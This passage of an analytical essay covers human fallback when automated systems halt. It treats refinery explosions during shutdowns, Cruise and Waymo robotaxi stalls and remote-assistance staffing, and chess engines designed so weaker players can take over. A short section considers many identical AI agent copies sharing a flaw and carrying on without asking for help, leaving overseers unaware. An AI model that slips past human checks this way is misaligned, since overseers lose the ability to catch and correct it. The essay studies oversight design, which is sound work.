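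Operators have to replace this barrier with steam, feeding enough into the reactor to raise its pressure above that on both sides. Any leak then carries steam outwards, so air and fuel do not meet.

### Torrance, February 2015

The trouble at Torrance began on 16 February, when the vibration of a turbine in the unit's exhaust reached a fixed limit. The control system automatically put the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil, the owner, called Safe Park. The system cut off the oil supply, shut down the main air blower, closed the catalyst valves and sent steam into the reactor. Oil kept circulating through the main column, and the electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust from the exhaust with charged plates that give off sparks, stayed on.

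In Safe Park, ExxonMobil relied on two barriers, the steam and a plug of catalyst on top of the closed valve below the reactor. Over six years, the abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve, and the plug drained out through the gap within minutes.

Operators tried four times to restart the turbine. Managers then decided to open it for inspection while the unit stayed in Safe Park. They did this under a special permission written in 2012, when staff had done the same thing without incident. The permission allowed steam flow as low as 2,000 pounds an hour, but the CSB found no analysis supporting that figure.

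On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a joint that workers had opened next to the turbine, so they could not safely fit the steel plate that would seal the joint. A supervisor ordered the main steam supply turned down, and by 7:16 the flow had fallen from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500. This was well above the permitted minimum, but the pressure in the reactor was now lower than in the main column, so fuel vapour flowed back through the reactor, the worn valve and the regenerator towards the precipitator.

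At 8:07 a maintenance supervisor's personal gas alarm went off, but work continued. At about 8:40 several more alarms went off, and operators began to evacuate the area. They also raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the fuel was already past the valve. The precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, so the consequences could have been much worse.

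People at Torrance had some warning. The control room display showed no catalyst in the reactor, and they could see the steam leaking. In notes from that morning, a manager asked about the 2012 permission, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" One operator had asked whether the steam flow should be much higher than 2,000 pounds an hour, and was told that the engineers had looked at it.

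ExxonMobil had no direct check on the last barrier. It judged the barrier by the flow of steam, but what mattered was the difference in pressure between the reactor and the main column. The exhaust had sensors for carbon monoxide because staff assumed that any fuel getting that far would have partly burned in the hot regenerator. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the fuel, so the fuel reached the exhaust without producing carbon monoxide and the sensors missed it.

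ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it safely, and it had set no limits at which staff had to shut the unit down completely. According to the CSB, staff did not shut it down anyway partly because restarting from Safe Park is faster, and partly because the company believed that a complete shutdown could be more dangerous. The accident at Superior three years later showed that this belief was reasonable.

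### Superior, April 2018

The shutdown at Superior was planned, as the refinery stopped the unit for maintenance about every five years. On 26 April, operators cut off the oil at about 5:40 in the morning and closed both catalyst valves within ten minutes. One valve had worn badly, as at Torrance, and the catalyst drained from the reactor even though operators went out and tightened the valve by hand.

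The refinery's written procedure required operators to keep the pressure higher in the regenerator than in the reactor, as it was when the unit was running. UOP, which had designed the unit, recommended keeping the reactor pressure higher during a shutdown. Because the regenerator pressure was higher, air flowed from the regenerator through the reactor and into the fuel side for about four hours. A compressor that was still running then pushed the air into vessels further along, where it mixed with flammable gas. Iron sulphide deposits in those vessels can ignite on contact with oxygen, and at about 9:58 two of the vessels exploded.

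The CSB calculated that a leak of about 0.2% of the air entering the regenerator over those four hours would have been enough for the explosion, if the leaked air collected in the vessels.

The explosion threw more than a hundred pieces of metal up to 1,200 feet. One of them punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which spilled about 17,000 barrels and caught fire two hours later. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, but nobody died, partly because many of the 800 to 900 people on site were on a break away from the unit. The damage came to about $550 million. The city evacuated 2,507 residents because of the smoke and the risk to a tank of hydrofluoric acid, which stood closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank did.

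The operator at the control board had never shut this unit down before, and neither had the head operator who helped him for the first hour and a half. The board operator told investigators that the small pressure difference the procedure called for was hard to hold, so he kept a larger one to be safe. The procedure had the direction of the difference wrong, so the larger difference pushed more air towards the fuel. The catalyst level gauge read close to zero but sometimes jumped, which he took to mean that some catalyst was left. The temperatures looked normal.

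Better training alone would not have given him the reading he needed, because the gauge that compared the two pressures could not show when the reactor's was higher than the regenerator's. It would have read zero, a limitation it had had since 1961. The reactor had no pressure gauge of its own, so even a crew that knew UOP's method could not have confirmed that the steam barrier was in place.

Some time before 8:00, the oxygen readings on four boilers in another part of the refinery rose from 3% to as much as 6%. The rise may have been a sign of trouble, because the boilers burned gas that came partly from this unit. The boiler operator called a technician to check the instruments, and by 8:30 the readings were back to normal. The CSB found no other unusual work that morning that could have changed the gas.

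The refinery had copies of UOP's instructions, but the CSB found no sign that anyone outside the operations department had reviewed the key safety steps of the shutdown procedure in at least 25 years. Operators had no simulator to practise on. They knew about Torrance, which is why the board operator switched off the precipitator first. Staff had learned that fuel could flow to the air side and explode, but they had not realized that air could flow the other way.

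### Why stopping removed the protection

Both units had run for years while their valves wore out. The wear did little harm because the circulating catalyst kept air and fuel apart. Stopping the units removed that barrier, and people then had to create another by adjusting steam and air.

Some of the backup protection also depended on the unit running. The carbon monoxide sensors at Torrance worked only when the regenerator was hot. At Superior, an automatic system closed the catalyst valves if the pressure across them fell too low, but during a shutdown the valves were already closed. The catalyst gauges also became harder to read because they were designed for moving catalyst.

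According to the CSB, many units now have automatic systems that cut off the oil, close the valves and inject steam. Operators usually still have to set the pressures afterwards. UOP said this step is hard to automate because a sudden change can blow catalyst out of the vessels. A crew that presses the stop button therefore faces several hours of skilled work, which it may do once in five years.

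A nuclear reactor can also be dangerous after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is roughly 6 to 7% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% some hours later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. The cooling pumps have to keep running, but the stopped reactor no longer generates electricity for them. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling.

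### How often stopping goes wrong

The most widely quoted figures come from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time starting up, shutting down or in other unusual operation, but at least half of process safety incidents happen then. If the figures were exactly 10% and 50%, an incident would be nine times as likely in an hour of unusual operation as in an hour of normal running.

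The evidence for this popular claim is older and thinner than readers might expect. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* traces the claim to a 1998 study of 500 incidents. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* credits the figure of one half to a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil. That study appears to be the Chemical Processing article, which two ExxonMobil Chemical employees wrote using the earlier research, so readers could easily count one source as two.

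The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, estimated that 60 to 75% of major incidents in continuously running plants from 1970 to 1989 happened outside normal operation, which it defined broadly to include jobs such as taking samples. Safety+Health also reports the Center's finding that incidents are five times more likely during start-up than in normal operation. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) examines more than 50 incidents linked to start-ups and shutdowns. These cases can help explain such accidents, but they can't be used to estimate their share of all accidents.

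I trust the direction of these figures more than their size. They also don't measure how dangerous it is to stop. "Unusual operation" includes emergencies, so in some of these incidents an existing problem led to the shutdown. The headline figures also combine stopping with starting. This matters less for human fallback, because a plant that people stop will usually have to start again.

Most shutdowns end safely. The United States has about 90 of these cracking units. If each stops for maintenance every five years, there are about 18 planned shutdowns a year, or 450 in 25 years, not counting emergencies. The CSB's two reports describe four explosions in such units between 1994 and 2018 in which fuel and air mixed, not all of them during planned shutdowns. The agency knows of others, but even several times that number would be a small share of the shutdowns.

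Neither accident is a reason to leave a failing machine running, because automatic stops also prevent accidents that never appear in the statistics. The automatic stop at Torrance worked as intended, stopping a turbine that was shaking badly enough to risk serious damage. The explosion came almost two days later, after people had kept the unit in standby with one of its two barriers missing. A complete shutdown, done correctly, would probably have prevented it.

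### What makes a safe state real

A safe state must meet three conditions, and Safe Park met none of them in 2015. Engineers must define the state in advance, including the readings that would prove the plant is in it and the limits at which people must do something else. The plant must be able to reach that state from every state in which it is allowed to run. The safe state must then last without further skilled action. The same conditions apply when a law requires designers to let an AI system "halt in a safe state", or when a driverless car stops in traffic.

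The first requirement is the easiest to meet. According to a later CSB document, Torrance's new owner wrote a procedure for Safe Park after the accident and set the precipitator to switch off whenever the main air blower stops.

Meeting the third may require new equipment. A steel plate in the pipe between the reactor and the main column separates fuel from air without steam or anyone's attention. At Superior, the vessels exploded about two hours before operators could have inserted one. The refinery planned to rebuild the unit with a valve that could close off the pipe earlier. This would shorten the dangerous period but not remove it, because operators would still have to manage the pressures until they could close the valve.

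Whether a procedure brings a plant to a safe state depends on the plant's condition at the start. During the 2012 inspection at Torrance, staff cut the main steam supply to about 6,500 pounds an hour without incident. In 2015 they kept it higher, at about 7,500, but the unit exploded. The catalyst plug had held in 2012 but not in 2015, when the pressure in the main column was also about twice as high because a worn heat exchanger was leaking light fuel into it. Nobody checked whether the procedure that had worked in 2012 would work under the 2015 conditions.

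An optimizer could create the same problem by moving the plant to a new state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor must stay below 175 °C and is cooled partly by its cold feed. When the feed is cut off, the temperature rises by 20 °C before it falls. Operators who have always run the reactor at 145 °C can stop it safely at any time, because it peaks at 165 °C. An optimizer then finds that 160 °C gives a better yield. Running at that temperature breaks no limit, but stopping would now take the reactor to 180 °C. A safety system that can only cut off the feed could not help, because the feed would already be off.

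The obvious remedy is to keep the optimizer below 155 °C. More generally, its owner could let it move only to states from which a simulated shutdown stays within the limits. This would reduce yield somewhat, but much less than restricting the optimizer to conditions that operators have run before, because staff would only need to know how to leave a new state safely, not how to run the plant in it. I think this is the better choice for a plant with a good model and a simple shutdown.

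It would be harder for a cracking unit. The 20 °C rise in the example is known, but a real plant's behaviour during a stop may change with its operating state, and a unit that shuts down every five years provides very little data on how it stops. A model fitted to normal running would describe moving catalyst, but the danger comes after the catalyst has settled. Wear is also a problem, because the eroded valves at both refineries had little visible effect on production. An optimizer that measured only yield and energy would not have penalized a state that depended on those valves to stop safely. The owner would have to stop the plant to have the valves inspected.

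## Robotaxis that stopped and the people meant to help them

A car is much easier to stop than a refinery unit, so companies that run driverless taxis use stopping as their main fallback. When the software meets something it cannot handle, the car stops or pulls over and can contact remote staff for help. Both stopping and remote help have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise car moved when it should have waited for a person. In December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked the streets while waiting for human help.

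### A pull-over with someone under the car

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the accident of 2 October 2023 from two reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

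About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which a car should usually move out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her legs made a wheel slip and the software reacted. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

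The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because something was in the road ahead, but by then she was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never connected them with the pedestrian it had detected earlier.

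Engineers call the goal of such a pull-over a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The Cruise car had already stopped. Pulling over would have reduced the risk from other traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software could not reliably detect whether anyone was. Like the standby mode at Torrance, the pull-over was safe only from some starting states.

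Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that the car pulled over so quickly because stranded Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

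Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. It also found that the car could have avoided the woman completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise behaved afterwards and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The contract remote staff knew about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team didn't work it out until early the next morning.

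California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company had not told it about the dragging when they met the morning after the accident. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

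### Waiting for an answer in a blackout

Collisions are rare, so a car that waits for a person's help after one causes little disruption. Waymo's cars also waited for help at some traffic lights, which became a problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before going. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted them to its current number of cars.

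Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car that has asked for confirmation stays stopped until someone answers. This caused little trouble in the first few hours of the blackout. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars remained at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so it overstates failures. But people had to retrieve a car in person at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

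The requests rose at the same time because the cars ran the same software, with the same cautious rule, and all encountered dark traffic lights. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

The blackout also overloaded the people who were supposed to help when remote assistance failed. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters moved another car themselves on a day when their department received 58% more calls than average. Mayor Daniel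 Lurie recalled in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. The city says its records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis and that this effect is hard to separate from the blackout's.

There had been a smaller warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

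### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 cars, that each car needs help once every ten hours, and that each request takes two minutes to handle. That is 100 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which keeps about 3.3 people busy. Some requests will overlap by chance, but if the cars need help independently of each other, ten people can handle the overlap more than 99.9% of the time. A company that employs ten will therefore seem to have more than enough staff.

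If every car sends a request within the same ten minutes, the requests add up to 2,000 minutes of work. Finishing that work in ten minutes would take 200 people. The ten on duty would need three hours and twenty minutes.

The gap widens as the fleet grows. Chance variation matters less in a large fleet, so a little over 50 people would meet the same 99.9% standard for 10,000 cars. That is about half as many per car, but a simultaneous failure would require 2,000 people. On ordinary days, the company's data would make it seem safe to keep cutting the number of assistants per car.

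Real fleets also have few assistants per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo explains in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to ensure it has enough staff. Forecasts based on this data work well for rush hours but not for a blackout.

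The total amount of work on 20 December may not have been excessive. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a two-minute answer, about 39 people could have handled them had they been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each took, and its assistants were also covering other cities. Still, the estimate suggests that the timing of the requests was a large part of the problem. Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure".

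### Fewer requests and fewer cars

Waymo responded mostly by reducing how often its cars ask for help. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company can then message the whole fleet, and cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

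This is much cheaper than keeping 200 people on standby, but it removes the human check in exactly the conditions it was meant for. The trade is probably a good one for dark signals, because Waymo has thousands of crossings to learn from, but the approach will not help when the next surge has a cause nobody has planned for.

A company can also reduce the number of cars in advance. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had been tracking the storm and cut its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, but the problem was far smaller than in December. This method only works for events that are forecast, unlike a substation fire.

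Even planned events can strand robotaxis. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that those cars had drained their batteries while idling. A waiting car uses power, so it cannot stay stopped in traffic indefinitely.

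San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because the state does. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. Dispatchers had waited 50 minutes, and Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, said the law requires a response within 30 seconds. He said Waymo needed a much larger workforce it could call on in emergencies (The Voice of San Francisco). The city asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address.

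State and federal rules still barely address how many remote staff a company needs. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found no federal standards for remote assistance, and all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

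Regulators have acted faster on driving errors. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month the company recalled its software because of faults in handling closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The second fault also matters in a blackout, when police take over from the traffic lights, because a car that no longer asks for help at a dark signal still has to understand the officer directing traffic there.

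### Why remote staff advise and do not drive

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and suggest paths, while the car does the steering and braking and can reject the advice. One reason for this arrangement is delay. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an American assistance centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from one abroad. In the time it takes to send a picture and receive a command, a car at 25 mph will have moved 11 feet with an American centre or 18 feet with one abroad, before counting the person's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Advice such as "go around the parked truck" stays valid for longer than a steering command, and the car can still brake for a cyclist if the connection drops.

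Advising also takes less time than driving remotely. A remote driver has to stay with one car, but a Waymo assistant usually spends seconds on a request and then moves on to another car. Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

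The car can reject a remote assistant's advice, but this safeguard is imperfect. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Despite these stoppages, Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while its cars had about three, a reduction of 95%. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. The comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in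 advance.

Crash statistics leave out the harm done when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. But the safety benefit of robotaxis is large enough that a city would probably suffer more injuries if it replaced them with human drivers to avoid an occasional mass stall. It would be better to keep the robotaxis and fix the human fallback.

### Many copies of one model

The staffing calculation also applies to other kinds of AI. A company might run 1,000 copies of one AI model as agents, each asking an employee for help once every ten hours. Because the copies are alike, a bad update or an unfamiliar change in a program they all use could stop all of them in the same ten minutes. Human workers rarely all get stuck on the same thing at once, because they differ in training and habits.

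Problems are also easier to handle when the car asks for help. The Cruise car's software misunderstood the situation, so the car did not wait for help, and other cars with the same software could have made the same mistake. If 1,000 copies of a model share such a flaw, they may all keep working without asking for help, and the staff will receive unusually few requests.

A company can make simultaneous failures less likely by updating a few copies at a time or by using a different model for part of the work. It can also choose tasks that can wait. The number of people needed is roughly the number of stuck copies, times the minutes each one takes to sort out, divided by the minutes they can safely wait. If 1,000 copies get stuck and each takes two minutes to sort out, the company needs 200 people if the copies can wait ten minutes, but only about four if they can wait eight hours. An agent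 halfway through a spreadsheet can probably wait eight hours, but one controlling a chemical process may not have even ten minutes.

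## Chess positions handed from a superhuman engine to a weaker player

Having enough people free to take over does not help if they cannot continue the work. When reactor crews and students took back control in experiments, the work was familiar. Chess can be used to test unfamiliar work, because a superhuman engine can lead a game into positions that a weaker player would never have reached. Players who copy an engine's move often cannot follow it up.

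Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build engines that a much weaker player could replace at any moment.

### A coin toss before every move

In the main experiment, a strong engine and a program called Maia share each side of the board. Maia learned from millions of online games to choose the moves people at a given level would choose. Most tests used its weakest version, which imitates players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, at about the 20th percentile. Before each move, a coin toss decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult each other.

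The opposing team pairs another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The teams differ only in their strong partner, so if a new engine's team scores more than 50%, counting a draw as half a win, the new engine is a better partner than Leela.

Hamade and colleagues built three such engines. Tree adds search to Maia, so it picks moves that work out well if everyone keeps playing like Maia. Expector simulates the four ways the next two coin tosses could fall for each of five promising moves, then plays the move with the best average chance of winning. These simulations require models of the other three players. Attuned is Leela trained further on games in which Leela and Maia shared each side.

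All three were better partners than Leela, and Expector did best, with 66.5%. In ordinary chess, with no partners, Leela beat all three. Expector scored 14% against it, Attuned 12.5% and Tree 0.5%. Their weakness does not explain why they were better partners, because a team of two Maias lost to Leela's team.

The researchers also estimated how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. Maia's moves reduced it by an average of 3.37 percentage points when Maia was paired with Expector and 4.21 when it was paired with Leela. Expector's own moves reduced it by 1.37 points and Leela's by 1.16. Expector therefore lost about 0.2 points more per move than Leela, but Maia lost about 0.8 points less per move as Expector's partner, a difference four times as large. An engine's strongest move can leave a weaker successor in a position it plays badly, and designers can train the engine to avoid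 this if they accept somewhat weaker play.

However, some of that gap arose because Expector also set traps for the other team's Maia, which raised the 4.21 figure. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its own teammate scored 57%. The 57% is the better guide for designing a plant that people can take over, since a plant has no rival operator to trick.

Expector's help also lasted no longer than the two half-moves it looked ahead (a half-move is one side's turn). Tree and Attuned helped for longer. Their Maia partners still did better than Leela's when neither strong partner had made either of the last two half-moves. An operator who takes over for a whole shift needs this longer-lasting help. The experiment provides little evidence about such long takeovers because the strong partner soon returns, and the chance that Maia has to make its team's next five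 moves alone is only one in 32.

### The price of being ready

By the usual rating formula, a score of 14% puts Expector about 315 points below Leela. Hamade and colleagues rate their version of Leela at about 3050, so Expector would still play like a leading grandmaster. Part of the gap came from preparing for handovers that never happened in ordinary chess, but some of it may have come from Expector's shallower search.

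Suppose someone must choose between the two engines without knowing whether a game will involve handovers. Against an opponent with Leela, Leela has an expected score of 50% with or without handovers. Expector's expected score is 16.5 percentage points higher than that in games with handovers and 36 points lower in games without them, so it is the better choice only if at least 69% of games involve handovers. If one game in a hundred did, its result would have to matter about 216 times as much as an ordinary game's to justify choosing Expector.

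Some real systems have stakes like that, since a refinery explosion does far more harm than a slightly lower yield. In a system that people can stop safely and restart the next day, a design like Expector's would give up too much normal performance. A milder design gives up less but may also achieve less. One version of Attuned scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but only 52% as a partner.

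### Partners who don't match the model

No people took part in these games, and the engines were usually prepared for the exact partner they played with. Hamade and colleagues also tested Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, but let it plan only with a generic Maia of similar strength. Its median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, but it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23.

The researchers also weakened Stockfish, another leading engine, until it played about as well as Maia but chose very different moves. With this partner, engines designed for Maia lost to Leela's team. They had adapted to Maia's style of weak play and were not good partners for weak players in general.

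A plant's owner could train an optimizer in the same way, by interrupting it at random in a simulator and letting a model of an operator take over. The optimizer's score would depend partly on how well the simulated operator did. The optimizer could then use new operating states that a successor could manage, which a rule confining it to conditions people have already run would prevent. But the chess results suggest that a model of today's veterans might prepare it badly for recruits who have never run the plant by hand. The owner would need to train it with several kinds of simulated operator and then test it with real ones.

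### How hard an engine's line is to follow

Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Two positions with the same advantage can differ greatly in how many precise moves a player needs to keep it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) proposes a way to measure this difficulty.

The model compares the best move with the second-best. If the gap between them is Δ centipawns, the player finds the best move with probability

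p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ describes the player's skill. A player with a small Δ₀ can detect small differences between moves. If the two moves are equally good, the formula gives 50%, and as the gap grows the probability approaches 100%. The chance of following a whole line is the product of the probabilities for each half-move.

Suppose that a line has eight half-moves with a gap of 50 centipawns at each. The model then gives these results:

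| Modelled player | Δ₀ | Chance of finding one half-move | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Intermediate | 50 | 73.1% | 8.2% |
| Beginner | 100 | 62.2% | 2.3% |

The gap between the expert and the beginner does not look very large on a single half-move, but after eight half-moves the expert is about 40 times as likely to have succeeded. An engine's assessment that a position is good may therefore be correct if the engine keeps playing but useless to a weaker player who takes over.

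These skill levels are assumptions. Barthelemy took their order of magnitude from earlier research on players' decisions and found similar results with somewhat different values. He did not ask anyone to follow the lines. The eight half-moves include four by the opponent, which a player has to foresee when planning. If only the player's own four count, the beginner's chance rises to 15%.

A more serious problem is that the model treats every second-best move as a failure, however small the loss. With gaps of 5 centipawns, the expert has the same 2.3% chance of finding all eight half-moves as the beginner in the table, but each miss loses only a twentieth of a pawn. When a human takes over, the size of the loss from a miss matters as much as the probability of missing. A plant is easy to keep under control if the second-best correction is nearly as good as the best, even if nobody ever finds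 the best one.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures tension by how much trial moves change a program's forecast of who will own each part of the board. This measure does not require a guess about the player's skill. Engineers could do something similar in a plant simulator by making small changes to the valves and seeing how much the process changes.

A successor may need help with only a few of the difficult moves. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) ran games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, and let a full-strength copy make a few moves for one of them. That side scored about 0.51 points per game without help. One full-strength move at a random moment made no noticeable difference, and five at random moments raised the score only to 0.585. One move at a well-chosen moment raised it to about 0.71, and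 two such moves raised it to 0.82.

This is encouraging for plans that keep the AI as an adviser after people take over. However, the strong engine watched the whole game and decided when to step in. A person who had to decide when to ask for advice would miss some of those moments. Also, someone who has switched off an AI because it can no longer be trusted should not take its advice on the most important decisions.

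### How much of a head start people need

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, show how large an advantage a person needs to hold out against a superhuman opponent. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 in a series of fast games against a version of Leela that started without a knight, an advantage worth about three pawns, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 with a rook's advantage, although he drew an earlier, even faster match with a queen's advantage.

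Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these engines on home computers, described a slower event in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine replied at blitz speed. Leela started each game without one of its rooks, which gave its opponents a winning position by textbook standards. It still won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, well above most club players. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela gradually reduced its opponents' lead until they made a serious error that made the game close, and then usually won through their smaller errors.

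More time helps the weaker player a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games. In ordinary play, someone with a 588-point lead would score about 97%. Grandmaster Awonder Liang's games at knight odds, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), show a similar pattern. Liang lost six and drew four of the games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the others. An operator who can slow a process down before taking over may gain more than one who has had better training.

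The engines have also improved. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network trained specially for these games. It gave Aleksandr Lenderman, another grandmaster, a knight's advantage and still won 14 of 18 games, with two draws. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Strong players could win $300 by coming out ahead over 30 blitz games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, scoring 20–14. Wins took more than 70 moves on average.

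These results would be too pessimistic for most plants, because the odds engines deliberately exploit their opponents' weaknesses, which equipment such as a distillation column does not do. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that the engines choose moves that would be mistakes against a perfect opponent but cause people trouble. The comparison is closer for an AI that defends a computer network, because a person who takes over from it may face an attacker with an equally strong AI and might soon lose even a comfortable lead.

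### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

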